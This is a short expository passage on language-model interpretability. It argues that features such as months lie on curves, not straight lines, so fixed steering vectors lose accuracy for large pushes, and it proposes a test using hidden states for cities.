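The argument for curves is that a direction can be accurate in one place and wrong in another. On the circle of months, the direction of travel at January is (0, 1). Pushing January in that direction by one month's arc, 0.52, gives a point at an angle of 28 degrees, close to February's 30. Pushing by six months' arc, 3.14, should reach July but gives an angle of only 72 degrees, between March and April. Even a stronger push never gets past April, and the same push applied at July moves backwards through the year. Curvature could therefore partly explain why the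 effect of ordinary steering varies across inputs and why strong pushes have diminishing effects.

On this view, a fixed steering vector works for small changes, but larger ones require its direction to change along the way. The theory of word statistics gives some support to both sides, because it derives parallelograms from two-valued attributes and curves from continuous ones. It doesn't yet account for hierarchies, such as animals divided into mammals and birds, and it explains little about traits like flattery that no set of words identifies.

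The two views lead to different predictions for places. If hidden states for cities lie on a smooth curved surface, offsets between cities that are the same distance and compass bearing apart should be almost parallel for neighbouring pairs of cities, and less parallel the further the pairs are from each other. If the map is flat and the offsets differ only because each city has its own peculiarities, they should be equally far from parallel whatever the distance between the pairs.
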